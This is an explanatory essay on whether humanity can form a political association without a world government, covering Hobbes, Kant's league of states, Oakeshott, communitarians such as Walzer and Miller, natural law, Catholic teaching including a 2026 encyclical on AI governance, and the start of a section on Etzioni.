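# Can Global Society Be a Political Association Without a World Government?

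## What a political association is and why it might need a government

A world government, or world state, would be a single authority with the final say over everyone on earth and the means to enforce it. None exists. Nearly two hundred states divide the world's land and people between them, and none of them recognises a political superior. They nevertheless trade, sign treaties, send judges to common courts and sit together in bodies such as the United Nations. Political philosophers disagree about how to describe this arrangement. Some see separate political units that have made bargains with one another, while others see the beginnings of a political union of states, or of humanity itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) traces plans to complete such a union from Dante, the medieval Italian poet who wanted a universal emperor to judge between kings,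 to the projects that followed the two world wars. Thomas Hobbes and Immanuel Kant shaped much of the debate about whether humanity needs a world government, which depends on what counts as a political association.

### Five words that people run together

A society is a group of people who interact with one another. They trade, marry, quarrel and spread disease. In this thin sense, a global society has long existed. Kant wrote in *On Perpetual Peace* (1795) that dealings between peoples had spread so far that a violation of rights in one place was felt everywhere.

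A community is a group of people who share a life, which usually means a language or a faith, some common memories and a sense of who belongs. The traders on a stock exchange form a society but hardly a community. A scattered people can remain a community for centuries without political institutions of its own.

A political association is a set of people or states bound as members by common rules, which are made, judged and applied through recognised public procedures. Without a definite membership, nobody could tell whom the rules bind. Without common rules, members would have only separate bargains with one another. Without public procedures, each member would decide alone what the rules mean, as people do with the etiquette of queueing.

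A state is a political association that claims supreme authority over the population of a territory and backs the claim with force. A government is the set of offices and people that run a state at a given time. An election can replace the government without replacing the state.

A world state would add finality and force to a global political association. The bare definition doesn't specify whether one body or several make and judge the rules, whether a member may refuse a ruling, or what happens to a member that does. In a world state, a single authority makes and judges the rules, no one can appeal past it, and it compels members who refuse to comply. The dispute is over whether a global political association needs this finality and force. Terry Nardin argues in *Globalization and the Public Realm* that institutions hold a legal order together by enacting laws, settling disputes about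 their meaning and making sure that people perform their obligations. The last of these is ambiguous, since "making sure" could mean anything from requiring members to file reports to using an army.

### Civil association and enterprise association

Rules can hold people together in two different ways, and the English philosopher Michael Oakeshott built much of *On Human Conduct* (1975) around the difference. In an enterprise association, members share a purpose and the rules exist to serve it, so there is no reason to keep a rule that no longer does. Oakeshott's example was the university. Liberty Fund (2024) quotes his definition of an enterprise association as "a many associated in the pursuit of a substantive enterprise". Nardin's international examples are alliances and free trade zones.

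A civil association has no purpose of its own. Its members live under common laws and pursue their own ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Oakeshott* illustrates this with Hobbes's image of hedges that keep travellers on the road without determining their destination. Drivers on a public highway are in roughly this position, since they are strangers with different errands who all keep to the same side. The closest equivalent between states is the general law of treaties and embassies, which binds enemies as well as allies and leaves both free to pursue their own ends. Oakeshott thought a civil association requires more than a shared practice, which speakers of a common language have without forming one. It requires laws, and further rules for recognising, altering and enforcing them.

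Actual states mix the two. Nardin observes that a state at war becomes an enterprise to some extent, even when its people are fighting to defend a civil order.

The distinction matters for global society because it changes how much humanity would have to agree on. A worldwide enterprise association would need a worldwide purpose, while a civil association needs only members who acknowledge a common authority, which Nardin argues people can do even if they disagree about nearly everything else. He sketches three forms that a civil association beyond the state could take: a world state, a society of states, and a confederation of law-governed states. Oakeshott also gives a reason to prefer civil association wherever membership is compulsory. People in an enterprise association stay free because they can leave it, but citizens often cannot leave their state, and nobody could leave a world state.

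Oakeshott judged whether a law is a proper one by the standards already present in the way a community argues about its laws, not by the law's results or by a universal standard such as human rights. Diplomats and international lawyers may have a tradition of that kind, but it is much less clear that humanity as a whole does. Civil association may therefore need some of the shared life it seemed able to do without.

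### Hobbes's argument for a common power

Nardin also maintains that a government keeps its authority even when it rules ineffectively. Hobbes, by contrast, argued in chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (1651) that law without power behind it is not law.

Hobbes's argument starts from equality. People differ in strength, but the weakest can kill the strongest by stealth or with helpers, so strength makes nobody safe. Because people are roughly equal in ability, they are equally hopeful of getting what they want, and when two people want something they cannot both have, they become enemies. Anyone who plants a field must then expect others to come in a group and take the crop, and perhaps the planter's life or liberty as well. The sensible precaution is to strike first and keep mastering others until no one is left who could be a threat. Even people who would be content to live within modest bounds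 have to do this, because others enjoy conquest for its own sake and will sooner or later defeat anyone who only defends. Hobbes thought people also fight for reputation, as well as for gain and safety, and that a smile or a difference of opinion could be enough to provoke them.

The outcome is a war of everyone against everyone. Hobbes meant a period in which everyone knows that the others are ready to fight and has no assurance to the contrary, even if fighting is not constant. He compared it to foul weather, which is a run of days on which rain is likely. Nobody farms, builds or trades during such a war, because nobody can count on keeping the proceeds. Nor can anyone complain of injustice, because "where there is no common power, there is no law."

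In chapter 17, Hobbes argues that people love liberty but accept restraint because they want to stay alive and live better. He thinks they will keep their agreements only if there is a visible power and they fear punishment. A political association therefore cannot exist before it has an enforcer, because without one it has no rules that bind anyone.

As evidence, Hobbes pointed out that his readers locked their doors at night even in a country with laws and armed officers. This shows distrust, but it falls well short of showing that no group could live by common rules without a sovereign, since a locked door guards against a few thieves and most neighbours never try to break in. Hobbes conceded that the war of all against all had never prevailed throughout the world. His best continuing example of armed parties with no one above them was the relation between kings.

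Hobbes did not extend his argument for a common power to sovereigns, though by his own reasoning they too should submit to one. He wrote that they live in "the state and posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in each other's countries. The one reason he gave for exempting them was that rulers protect their subjects' industry by keeping up this posture, so the misery of individuals without a state does not follow. Subjects of hostile kings still farm and trade. Hobbes also thought leagues between states were lawful, and profitable for as long as they last.

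That is a judgement about how much damage wars between states do, not an objection in principle to a world state. The Abbé de Saint-Pierre judged differently. In 1713 he applied Hobbes's logic to the princes of Europe, proposing a permanent congress to settle their disputes and a joint war against any prince who defied it. Jean-Jacques Rousseau, commenting on the plan in 1756, thought that by forming states to prevent private wars, people had started national wars "a thousand times more terrible". He found the Abbé's federation perfectly rational, but thought that only a revolution could bring it about and that the revolution might do more harm than the federation would prevent.

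### Kant's choice between a league and a world republic

Kant had a different reason for thinking a state is necessary. As *Kant's Theory of Peace* (Kleingeld 2006) explains, he argued that because people are free, any of them might violate the freedom of any other, and that this possibility is enough to require laws backed by force. His argument does not depend on people being aggressive.

Ulas (2021), in *Institutionalising Kant's political philosophy*, follows the philosopher Arthur Ripstein in dividing the work of Kant's state into three tasks. Suppose someone fences off a field where there is no law. They impose a duty on everyone else to keep out, although nobody else has agreed to it. A legislature can replace this one-sided claim with a public rule. If the neighbours disagree in good faith about where the fence should run, a judge can decide. Finally, Kant held that nobody has to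 respect another's field without an assurance that others will respect theirs, and he thought this assurance required an executive with coercive power.

States with no authority above them seem to be in the same position as the neighbours. Kant thought so too, and said that reason requires states to leave their lawless condition as individuals did. But he arrived in stages at a proposal for a league that cannot compel its members.

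In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), Kant expected war and the cost of armaments to push states into a "league of nations". Even the smallest state would then get its security from a united power acting under the laws of a united will. Despite its name, this league would depend on force. Kleingeld notes that Kant's German word, *Bund*, can mean either a loose league or a federation with coercive powers.

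In his 1793 essay on theory and practice, Kant writes that the only remedy for the threat of war is enforceable public law to which every state must submit, a passage quoted in *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant*. He allows an alternative in another passage, which appears in *Kant on the despotic danger of a world state*. If a single commonwealth under one head would endanger freedom even more, by leading to despotism, states should instead form a federation under a law of nations that they have agreed on together.

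*On Perpetual Peace* proposes an alliance that would end all wars without taking power from any state or subjecting any to coercive law. A few paragraphs later, Kant writes that the only rational way for states to leave lawlessness is to accept public coercive laws and form a growing state of nations that would finally include all the peoples of the earth. But states do not want this, he adds, so in place of a world republic there can be only its "negative surrogate", an expanding alliance that holds war back but never removes the danger of it.

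In the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) the league is a "congress of states" to which governments bring their complaints for arbitration. Rights between states stay provisional until there is a universal union like the one that turns a people into a state. Kant now thought that such a union would be too large to govern. He called perpetual peace an unrealizable idea but held that there is a duty to keep moving closer to it.

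Most readers have taken the league as a substitute for the world republic rather than a first stage on the way to it, according to Kleingeld in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*. They include the American philosopher John Rawls, who appealed to Kant when he set aside the idea of a world government. On this reading, Kant seems to contradict himself by giving up what reason demands because states dislike it, when much of his 1793 essay attacks that sort of excuse.

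Kleingeld defends the first-stage reading by distinguishing states from individuals. Individuals in a lawless condition gain by forming even a bad state, but states already have law within them. If some states could force others into a union, the strongest would set the terms and might destroy free institutions that a weaker country had built. Kant would also reject a well-meant conquest, because it would override the citizens' right to give themselves their own laws. The states' unwillingness to join is therefore a moral reason not to force them, though a world republic remains the ideal. Meanwhile, the league gives them a permanent place to settle disputes. Each war it prevents leaves countries freer to reform themselves, and eventually their peoples might choose a union voluntarily.

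Friedrich Gentz objected in 1800 to Kant's proposed league of states. He argued that states will honour a voluntary treaty only while none of them has both the will and the power to break it, so the league would keep the peace only when peace would have held without it. Kleingeld answers that mediation can prevent or shorten some wars even if it cannot stop them all, but she grants that Kant gave only a very sketchy account of how the league would work.

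Kleingeld holds that states have a duty to join the league but that nobody may force them to. That view is harder to reconcile with a passage from 1797, quoted in *The Law of Nations and the Problem of Supranational Coercion in Kant*, which gives states a right "to compel each other to abandon the state of war" and to set up a constitution for lasting peace.

Other philosophers think Kant's principles permanently rule out a world republic. Katrin Flikschuh argues that a state is a moral agent whose will is sovereign by nature, so it would contradict its nature by submitting to a superior, even voluntarily. Ripstein compares a state's territory to a person's body. A state does not acquire its land the way people acquire fields, so the only one of the three tasks that remains between states is settling honest disagreements, which requires a court but not a legislature or an executive.

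Ulas replies to Flikschuh and Ripstein with the case of an asylum seeker. Kant held that a country may not turn a stranger away if doing so would destroy him, but the country and the stranger may disagree about the danger. The stranger has no voice in a league of states, and a country that lost the case before the league's court could leave the league and expel him. So even if Flikschuh and Ripstein are right about relations between states, the stranger would have no legal security.

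The first-stage reading fits Kant's texts better, mainly because in 1797 he still called it a duty to approach the larger goal. In practice, though, the readings differ little for a long time, because Kant offered no test for when the world is ready and once guessed in his lectures that it might take thousands of years. They differ over whether power should move to a common court. Someone who sees the league as a stage has a reason to welcome each transfer, provided that the members consent, while a follower of Flikschuh has a reason to resist it.

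### Three questions for every position

Hobbes, Kant and every later position can be compared on who the members are, what binds them and who enforces the rules. In Hobbes's commonwealth, the members are individuals, fear of punishment holds them to their agreement, and the sovereign enforces it. He found no enforcer between commonwealths and therefore no association, only leagues that last as long as they suit the parties. Kant's world republic would have states as members, and their citizens through them. Public law would bind them, and a federal power would enforce it. His league has only states as members. A duty to seek peace and a shared commitment to arbitrate bind them, but nobody enforces either.

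## The communitarian case that political association stops at the nation

Communitarians, unlike Hobbes and Kant, think that what people need in order to live under law depends on who they are. They hold that political authority and obligation rest on membership in a community with a shared life or shared understandings, and many of them think the nation is the largest such community. On this view, treaties can link nations but cannot make humanity into one body of citizens. Well-known defenders of the position include the American political theorist Michael Walzer and the British political philosopher David Miller.

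### Worlds of common meanings

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer argued that nobody can say how a good should be distributed without knowing what it means to the people who share it. Medieval Europeans treated the care of souls as a public matter and provided churches and priests for everyone, while people had to find their own doctors. Modern Europeans do the reverse. Each arrangement reflected people's own idea of what everyone needs. Walzer thought that a political community comes closest to a world of common meanings, because language, history and culture come together there more than anywhere else. He wrote that making the whole globe the setting for justice would require imagining a community that does not yet exist.

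One worry is that the "shared" meanings may belong only to those in power. Walzer answered that members can turn their community's own ideals against its rulers, but he was much more doubtful about outsiders doing it for them. In "The Moral Standing of States" (1980), he argued that foreigners must normally presume some fit between a government and its people, because they know too little to judge otherwise. He imagined that a revolution in Algeria had produced a repressive regime, and that Sweden could put a chemical in the water supply that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats with no sense of loss. He thought the Swedes should not use it, because Algerians are entitled to a politics of their own making. The presumption of fit fails when a government massacres, enslaves or expels its people.

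That exception depends on a morality that crosses borders. In *Thick and Thin* (1994), Walzer described watching on television as people marched in Prague in 1989 with signs that read "Truth" and "Justice". He knew at once what they meant, since anyone can recognise official lies and arbitrary arrests. He could not have said what health system the marchers wanted, and they would probably have disagreed with him about it. Thin morality is the part that many moralities have in common, such as the condemnation of murder, torture and tyranny. A thick morality is the full set of ideas by which a particular people lives.

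Walzer did not set out a single argument against global political association in steps, but these works support one:

1. Coercion is legitimate only if the people subject to it can recognise the rules as an expression of understandings they share.
2. Only political communities, which are mostly national, have understandings rich enough to support a full body of law.
3. Humanity as a whole shares only a thin morality.
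4. A global authority could therefore legitimately enforce only a thin set of rules.

This limits what a global authority may do but does not rule one out. A world state that stopped wars and massacres and left everything else to the nations would enforce only what nearly everyone already accepts. Walzer therefore needed another reason to reject a world state, and his was that he expected it to harm the communities under it.

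### Walzer's seven ways of governing the world

In his lecture *International Society*, Walzer (1999) placed seven political arrangements on a line from complete centralisation to none. He published another version in the magazine *Dissent* in 2000, as "Governing the Globe". He judged each arrangement by how well it promotes peace, distributive justice, cultural pluralism and individual freedom, and warned that these aims conflict with one another. The table starts at the centralised end.

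| Arrangement | What Walzer thinks it gains | What he thinks it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Global state, with every adult a citizen directly under one centre | An end to war as we know it; the power to redistribute wealth between regions | Cultures that need to live apart; any chance for a region to become independent |
| Global empire, with one nation ruling the rest | Peace, apart from occasional rebellions; some autonomy for groups | Secure autonomy, individual rights and equality |
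| Federation of states, with a centre that can coerce them | Common rights that courts enforce; some redistribution | Political variety; equality between rich and poor states; anywhere outside to appeal or move to |
| States with global organisations, a strong international civil society and regional unions | The most openings for pursuing all four aims; the least risk of global tyranny | Any guarantee that someone will stop a massacre; a single arena for the world's poor; uniform rights |
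| States with global organisations and a strong international civil society | Public pressure on states to cooperate; practical help from volunteers | Prevention, since volunteers mostly react to crises; large-scale redistribution |
| States with weak global organisations, roughly the world of 1999 | Fewer wars between states | Protection from civil war and ethnic cleansing; progress on inequality |
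| Anarchy of sovereign states | Protection for cultures that have a state of their own | Peace, because war leads to conquest, empire, rebellion and war again |

Walzer had little faith in Kant's hope that republics would make anarchy peaceful. The Kosovo war suggested to him that democracies will still fight if they can do it from the air. He thought that where democracies have kept peace with one another, it was partly because they had common enemies and formed alliances, so they had already left anarchy behind.

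Walzer opposed a global state because he could not see how it would make room for anything like the present range of ways of life. Differences of culture and religion would survive its founding, but like any existing state, it would need its citizens' loyalty and a political culture of its own. Some religious communities last only if they can stay separate, which is hard to reconcile with central rule over the whole earth. He thought Kant's warning about despotism applied to groups more than to individuals.

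Walzer's account of empires complicates this prediction. He called imperial rule of the Ottoman kind, which gave religious communities partial legal autonomy, the most stable form of toleration in history. Central rule over many peoples can evidently leave them alone, so Walzer's fear must be that a state of equal citizens would demand more loyalty than an emperor does. That is plausible, but it is a factual claim, and the lecture contains little evidence for it. Koenig-Archibugi (2024) makes this complaint about the whole debate in *The Universal Republic*. He lists Walzer and Miller among the many philosophers who do not go as far as endorsing a world state, and argues that such disagreements depend partly on factual assumptions that hardly anyone has tested systematically.

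Federation is the closest rival to the arrangement Walzer prefers. The member states would give up sovereignty but keep guaranteed powers, somewhat as American states do, and a much stronger United Nations could coerce those that defied it. Walzer expected a few states to dominate as long as wealth and power remained so unequal. He also expected the federal courts to make every member democratic in time, and admitted that as a democrat he ought to like this more than he did. He thought a people should reach democracy through its own politics, which might have produced a different kind of government. He conceded that a federation might defend minorities well, since Americans who suffer at the hands of local officials often turn to the federal government. But Americans who fail there can still appeal to an international body or emigrate, and citizens of a global federation could do neither.

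Walzer settled on what he called the third degree of global pluralism. States would remain, but bodies like the United Nations, cross-border associations of volunteers, and regional unions on the model of the European Union would constrain them. Some regional unions might share members. A failure in one place could prompt action in another, and others could imitate a success. Walzer said he wanted this not only for the sake of cultural difference but also because he thought peace, equality and liberty would fare better with many agents pursuing them.

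In this arrangement, Walzer wrote, "there is no assigned agent, no singular responsibility" for stopping the worst crimes, and political debate may go on until it is too late. This is a serious weakness in his position, because stopping massacres is what thin morality most clearly justifies. Walzer accepted the risk because he thought organisations built for swift, strong action are as likely to act cruelly as wisely.

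His preferred world would have extensive global governance without being a political association. People and states would belong to many bodies at once, each with its own rules, and whoever was willing to act would enforce them.

### What Miller thinks citizens must know about one another

The first premise of the argument from shared understandings is too strong. Citizens of the same country disagree bitterly about abortion or the death penalty and still mostly accept the law on both. They share a willingness to live with decisions they dislike. Miller has tried to explain what makes this willingness possible.

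In "Against Global Democracy" (2010), Miller rejected the idea that a world government could be democratic. His account of citizenship in *The idea of global citizenship* helps explain why. He begins with political relationships in general, in which people treat an authority's decisions as binding on the whole and do not pick which ones to obey. They put up with defeats because they expect to benefit from later decisions, and they do not demand things they know the others could never accept.

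Fellow citizens must also know who the other citizens are and expect them to look for agreement too. They must know enough about one another's beliefs and interests to tell which outcomes the others would accept. A secular voter may have a fair idea which rules for religious schools her devout neighbours would tolerate and which they would regard as persecution, but she is unlikely to know this about believers on another continent. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, adds mutual trust, which she and Miller both think a working democracy needs. Voters who lose an election, for example, have to believe that the winners will not abuse their power.

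Valentini defends global democracy as a distant ideal, but one of her examples supports Miller's doubts about global democracy today. She imagines a democratic world climate body voting that polluters must pay, which would oblige the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. She thinks it almost unthinkable that such a vote would pass today, and if it did, she thinks the United States would very likely refuse to comply. She concludes that global democracy is not feasible now.

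Miller also considers whether some people already act as global citizens. Human rights law protects people everywhere, but mostly by securing rights that they exercise within their own countries. Campaigners for Amnesty International act politically across borders, yet they have no duty to seek terms that a military junta could accept in good conscience. Someone who cuts her carbon footprint relies on others to do the same, but no common authority ensures that they do. For Miller, repainting the classrooms of a local school is part of a shared scheme in which neighbours can expect one another to take a turn, whereas travelling to Quito to repaint classrooms there is charity.

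Even within a nation, ordinary voters hardly seem to meet Miller's standard, since many simply vote for the party that suits their interests. Miller replies that party leaders practise reciprocity for them, for example by tacitly agreeing not to pursue popular measures that would badly hurt a minority. He adds that a widespread belief in equal rights may support this restraint. His reply weakens his case somewhat, because if leaders can largely practise reciprocity on voters' behalf, delegates to a world assembly might do so too, and diplomats already know a good deal about what other governments can accept. But there would be no worldwide public that expected such restraint from the delegates.

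Miller (2015), in *Is there a human right to democracy?*, describes what can happen when a poor and ethnically divided country introduces elections. A candidate needs only 51 per cent of the vote, and one way to get it is to pose as the champion of the largest group. Miller cites the legal scholar Amy Chua, who found that politicians in such countries can win votes by threatening a prosperous minority, such as the Chinese in Indonesia. He thinks the danger is greatest where one ethnic group is numerically dominant. No nation would be numerically dominant in a world electorate, since even India and China each have less than a fifth of the world's people. Minorities might be safer among shifting coalitions, unless the voters of poor countries formed a lasting bloc against those of rich ones, or the reverse.

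### India and Switzerland

Some democracies seem to manage without a common culture. Switzerland has four national languages. India's constitution lists twenty-two, and no language is the mother tongue of a majority of Indians. India also has more people than the whole world had when Kant was writing. In both countries, the losers of national elections generally accept the result, which suggests that citizens of a democracy don't have to share a language or a way of life.

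Communitarians reply that people in Switzerland and India share a national identity in addition to their narrower ones. In *On Nationality* (1995), Miller argued that the Swiss identify with their nation as well as with a canton, a language group and a religion. John Stuart Mill observed in 1861 that Switzerland had a strong national sentiment despite its internal differences. Walzer, too, acknowledged in *Spheres of Justice* that people sometimes share understandings within units smaller than the state, and thought such a state might have to adjust its decisions to fit them. Federalism is one way to do this. The Swiss leave much to the cantons, and in the 1950s India redrew its state boundaries largely along lines of language. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), Miller argues that boundaries should fall where they are likely to promote political equality and solidarity.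 Where a population finds it hard to live as one people, he thinks new federal units or secession can produce democracies that work.

This reply risks becoming circular. If every diverse democracy that survives counts as a nation because it survives, no example could show that democracy can survive without a nation. Communitarians need evidence that the common identity came first, but the history tends to count against them. Hibbert, in *Global Justice and Institutional Scope*, argues that political units grew first and that shared identity had to follow, created mainly through institutions. The Swiss adopted their federal constitution in 1848, a year after a civil war between cantons. Indian nationalists built much of their common cause in opposition to a colonial government that had brought the country under one administration.

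In a 2009 article that Hibbert discusses, Miller conceded that the scope of distributive justice can widen as people cooperate economically across borders or acquire regional identities, even without coercive institutions. Hibbert objects that Miller still treats solidarity as a precondition for justice, when institutions can help to produce it. On either view, the nation is the largest group in which enough solidarity has developed so far, and that could change.

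Other critics doubt that citizens need a common identity at all. Brock (2011), in *Global Governance*, disputes the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka's claim that real democratic deliberation requires a common nationality to generate trust and solidarity. Valentini accepts that some trust and minimal agreement on principles are needed, but points out that large democracies already consist mostly of strangers who feel no strong solidarity with one another. McBride, in *Identity, Unity, and the Limits of Democracy*, uses Northern Ireland to argue that a body of voters need not be an ethnic group, and that democratic politics can even address where a border should run. A communitarian could answer that Northern Ireland reached its power-sharing settlement after three decades of violence, and that the assembly has broken down several times since.

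Communitarians can also point to the harm done by nation-building. French schools punished children for speaking Breton, and hundreds of thousands of people died in the partition of British India. Nations also built loyalty by defining themselves against neighbours, which humanity as a whole could not do. A world authority that tried to create a global people quickly might well put the kind of pressure on groups that Walzer feared. Yet India and Switzerland kept their many languages, so building a common citizenship does not always require suppressing differences. The two countries are good evidence against the claim that citizens need a common language or culture, but much weaker evidence against Miller's more modest claim that citizens need trust and some knowledge of one another, because both countries had generations to develop these.

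### Treaties and duties beyond the nation

Neither Walzer nor Miller thinks that nations may ignore the rest of the world. Miller writes that nobody could seriously deny the need for mechanisms beyond the state to deal with dangers such as nuclear war, and he regards global coordination on climate change as increasingly vital. He has no objection to a league of states like Kant's, but he objects to calling its inhabitants world citizens. He does not think that global mechanisms must be democratic to be acceptable. His ideal is "the globally concerned citizen", and he wants voters to take account of foreigners' interests, perhaps after their assemblies have invited outside representatives to make their case.

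Walzer wants a minimal set of human rights enforced universally, and he called for the United States to play a more active military and political role in places like Rwanda and Kosovo. In *Shared understandings, collective autonomy, and global equality*, Armstrong finds a surprising degree of sympathy for global distributive justice in Walzer's later work, though readers have usually taken Walzer for an opponent of it.

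Both writers can accept treaties because treaties require fairly little of ordinary citizens. Governments negotiate the terms, and each country ratifies them by its own procedures. A Kenyan and a Korean can live under the same treaty without knowing each other's beliefs. It is harder when a treaty creates a body that can make new decisions against a member's wishes, because the losing government must then accept defeat in the hope of doing better next time. Miller finds this weak reciprocity in every political relationship. By his own test, governments that regularly obey an international court when they lose already have a political relationship with one another, even though their peoples are not fellow citizens.

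## Communitarian accounts that treat humanity as one community

Communitarians need not treat the nation as the largest political community. If authority rests on membership in a community, it matters which groups count as communities, and Morrice (2000) complains in *The liberal-communitarian debate in contemporary political philosophy* that communitarians are vague about this. Families, workplaces, cities, churches and nations all shape people, and most people belong to several at once. Morrice sees no reason to think the nation state is the highest community by nature, since it has not always existed and may not last. Several popes, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang all argued from the value of community to political institutions for the whole world. They disagree about whether humanity is already a community.

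### The natural-law argument

Natural law is the doctrine that some moral rules bind all human beings because of what human beings are, whatever their rulers have enacted. In 1528 Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican theologian at Salamanca, concluded from it that the whole world is "in a sense a commonwealth" (quoted in Morrice), with the power to make just laws for everyone. Vitoria thought that part of this law of nations derives from natural law, that the rest binds because most of the world has consented to it, and that no kingdom could opt out.

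Vitoria and Francisco Suárez, a later Spanish theologian, both believed in a human community with a law but no government. In his 1539 lectures on the Spanish conquests in the Americas, Vitoria denied that either the emperor or the pope was lord of the world. Suárez wrote in 1612 that the human race keeps a moral and almost political unity however many kingdoms divide it, but he traced the law of nations to the customs of peoples rather than to a legislature.

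Morrice revives the idea to settle the dispute between liberals and communitarians. He looks for a community that is a moral reality, includes every individual, has room for all legitimate smaller communities and can be the source of universal values, and he concludes that only humanity qualifies. One of his reasons is that people have to exist before a community can shape them, so they may have needs and rights that don't depend on citizenship. Another is that it seems incoherent to hold that all morality is local. People who hold this view usually want communities to tolerate one another, but a duty of tolerance that holds everywhere is itself a universal rule. Morrice imagines a relativist troubled by the death threats against the novelist Salman Rushdie. She cannot condemn them in the name of free speech, or even national sovereignty, without treating that principle as more than a local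 custom.

Walzer could accept much of this, because his thin morality already condemns murder and tyranny everywhere, although Morrice thinks Walzer is not entitled to that morality given his other views. But Morrice uses "community" for a moral standing that people have, even hermits, whether or not they have ever dealt with one another. Walzer and Miller were asking about people who share a life, or at least know what to expect from each other. An argument about human nature cannot show that eight billion people are related in either way. It can show that they have duties to one another, but those duties do not settle whether anyone may give them all orders.

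Vitoria's own use of the law of nations is a warning that a formally equal right can favor one side in practice. He held that the peoples of the Americas owned their lands, and that the Spanish could not take them merely because the inhabitants were not Christians. But he also held that everyone had a right to travel, trade and preach abroad, and that the Spanish could go to war if the inhabitants persistently refused to allow this. Only the Spanish were sailing to the other side's lands, and they decided for themselves when someone had violated the right.

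### The popes' call for a world authority

Catholic social teaching is the body of church documents on political and economic life. Its central idea is the common good, which the French philosopher Jacques Maritain explained as a good of the whole society that must also benefit each member. A society that grew rich and powerful by oppressing some of its people would not have achieved it.

John XXIII (1963) made the best-known application to the whole world in *Pacem in Terris*, issued six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He reasoned that human beings are equal in dignity and form one family, so there is a good of the whole family as well as of each nation. Political authority exists to serve the common good and has to be effective at doing so. In his view, rulers had once been able to look after the universal common good well enough through diplomacy and treaties, but problems such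 as keeping the peace had outgrown these methods. He thought rulers now failed because they were equals and none had enough authority to settle matters for the rest, not because their motives were bad. He concluded that "the moral order itself" demands a public authority able to act worldwide.

This resembles Hobbes's argument with the fear taken out, since John XXIII thought that even sincere governments need a common power.

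He set two limits on this authority. The first was consent. In *Pacem in Terris* he ruled out imposing the authority by force, arguing that nations would rightly suspect an authority set up by the strong of serving the strong. The second was subsidiarity, a principle Pius XI had given its classic form in 1931, when he called it an injustice for a higher association to take over what smaller ones can do efficiently. John XXIII applied this principle to the world. In the paragraphs that Morrice quotes, the universal authority deals only with problems too grave, vast or urgent for individual states, and it may not take over the states' own functions. Its purpose is to create conditions in which governments, citizens and intermediate groups can do their own work more securely.

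Benedict XVI went further in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), published during the financial crisis. He called for a "true world political authority" to manage the global economy, bring about disarmament, secure food and peace, protect the environment and regulate migration. It would be governed by law, recognised by all nations and able to make every party comply with its decisions. That is much more power than Kant's league had, and it is close to the definition of a world state. Yet Benedict also warned that the governance of globalisation must be divided into several layers if it was not to produce a tyrannical universal power. He did not explain how an authority that can make every government comply would remain one layer among others.

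Francis loosened the proposal. In *Fratelli Tutti* (2020) he wrote that a world authority need not be a person but should at least promote more effective world organisations. In *Laudate Deum* (2023) he warned against confusing multilateralism (cooperation among many states) with a world authority concentrated in one person or an elite.

Leo XIV published *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical to deal extensively with AI, in May 2026. In *The Pope's Historic Encyclical*, Cusimano Love (2026), a political scientist who advises the Vatican's mission to the United Nations, reads it as an appeal to everyone to help govern the technology. Leo wants to "disarm" AI, meaning free it from military, commercial and political races for dominance. He rejects the assumption that technical power gives anyone the right to govern, and he thinks a more moral AI would not be enough if only a few people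 decided what counted as moral. His model is the rebuilding of Jerusalem, in which many groups each did a share of the work, and his counterexample is the Tower of Babel.

Leo sets three requirements for military AI. Responsibility must be traceable to people, the use of force must stay under effective human control, and the world must develop a shared international framework to curb the AI arms race. Only the framework would need new institutions, but it could be an ordinary treaty between states. Cusimano Love describes Leo's support for diplomacy and multilateral cooperation, and his praise for what the United Nations and the Refugee Convention have achieved. She reports no call for a world political authority of Benedict's kind. The investor Peter Thiel, lecturing near the Vatican, claimed that people who propose AI regulation are the Antichrist.

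John XXIII's reasoning would support something stronger than a framework. No state can end an arms race alone, so under the principle of subsidiarity the task belongs to a higher level. Governments that cannot agree on limits, or cannot trust one another to keep them, are in the position that he thought showed the need for a common authority. Leo's emphasis on many builders fits the other half of subsidiarity, which protects the lower levels from that authority.

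### Does a common good require a common ruler?

The Catholic argument depends on the claim that a group with a common good needs someone in charge of it. The legal philosopher John Finnis defended this claim in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980), where he argued that a group can choose between different ways of coordinating only by unanimity or by authority. Suppose every fishing nation sincerely wants to save a stock of tuna. They could cut every fleet by a third, close the fishery in alternate years, or set quotas according to past catches. Any of these plans might work, but only if every nation follows the same one, and wanting to save the tuna does not settle which one to adopt. A large group will seldom be unanimous, so it needs a procedure whose result the members accept even when they preferred another plan.

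This is a good argument for binding procedures, but it does not show that one body should run them all. Governments already manage tuna through five regional organisations that have no authority over air traffic or vaccines. Morrice similarly doubts that the common good of humanity entails a single authority with jurisdiction over all human affairs, and he shares the fear that such an authority would destroy cultural differences. He proposes several levels instead: a global authority for global issues, organisations above the state with particular functions, states themselves, and regional and local bodies. However, he describes the global authority as "supreme", which makes his plan more like a world federation than his doubts about world government suggest.

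It matters who is supreme because somebody has to decide which problems are too big for states. If the global authority decides, it sets the limits of its own power, but if each state decides for itself, any state can escape a rule by declaring the matter local. The European Union has had a legal principle of subsidiarity since 1993, and its record suggests that the principle does little to restrain a higher authority. National parliaments can demand a review of a proposed law if enough of them object, which happened three times in the procedure's first decade. The European Commission, which proposes the laws, withdrew one of the three while denying that it had breached the principle, and kept the other two. In the principle's first three decades, the EU's highest court struck down no law for violating it.

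The EU's members can leave, as Britain did. No state could leave a world authority, so a written promise of subsidiarity would have to protect states more than it has in Europe. States would be safer if they kept most of the money and all of the soldiers, but then the authority could not do what Benedict asked of it.

Separate bodies also have a weakness, because common goods can conflict. During an epidemic, a health organisation might want borders closed while a trade organisation wants them open. Governments now bargain over such conflicts and sometimes fail to settle them. Someone who finds this intolerable has a reason to want a final decision-maker, but that reason is the harm of leaving conflicts unsettled, not the mere existence of a common good.

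In *Man and the State* (1951), Maritain supported world government as a distant goal, but argued that one without a world political society beneath it would be a superstate imposed on people who had no will to live together. For the time being, he proposed only a council of wise advisers with no power. He left open how people might acquire the will to live together.

### Etzioni's route from shared security to community

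Amitai Etzioni, an Israeli-American sociologist, led a communitarian movement in the United States in the 1990s. He defined a community by criss-crossing bonds of affection among its members and a commitment to shared values, with a shared history and identity. Humanity did not meet this definition when he published *From Empire to Community* in 2004, but he thought it could come to do so, and that the process would begin with a superpower's police work.

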